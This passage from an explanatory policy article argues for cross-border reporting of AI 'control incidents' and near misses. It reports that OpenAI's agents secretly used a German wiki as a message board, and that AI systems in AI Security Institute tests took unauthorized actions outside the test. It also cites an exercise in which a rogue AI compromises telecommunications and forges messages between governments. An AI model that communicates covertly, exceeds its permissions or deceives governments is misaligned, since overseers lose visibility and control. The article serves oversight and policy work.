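0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60) ≈ 8%

These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI's slow detection matters. The company couldn't have warned anybody on July 13, because it didn't know what its agents had done. It has also been slow to share what it knew. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company kept quiet for weeks about agents using the wiki as a message board.

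On October 16, 2026, three American agencies took a first step toward better reporting by publishing voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits of its task or of human oversight without anyone directing it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes that countries also share reports of near misses. Each report would describe the agent's assigned task, the limit it broke, how people contained it and the evidence they had. If China had received many such reports before a serious accident, it would have more reason to believe the report of that accident.

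Near misses have already happened. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI systems had taken unauthorized actions outside the test in 10 of 122 runs, without causing harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this isn't the failure rate of ordinary AI products.

The channel also has to keep working during the attack. Participants in one RAND exercise expected a rogue AI to have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and Panda warns that an AI could forge messages between governments during a crisis. Officials would need a separate line and a way to verify who was speaking, and they would have to test both before a crisis.
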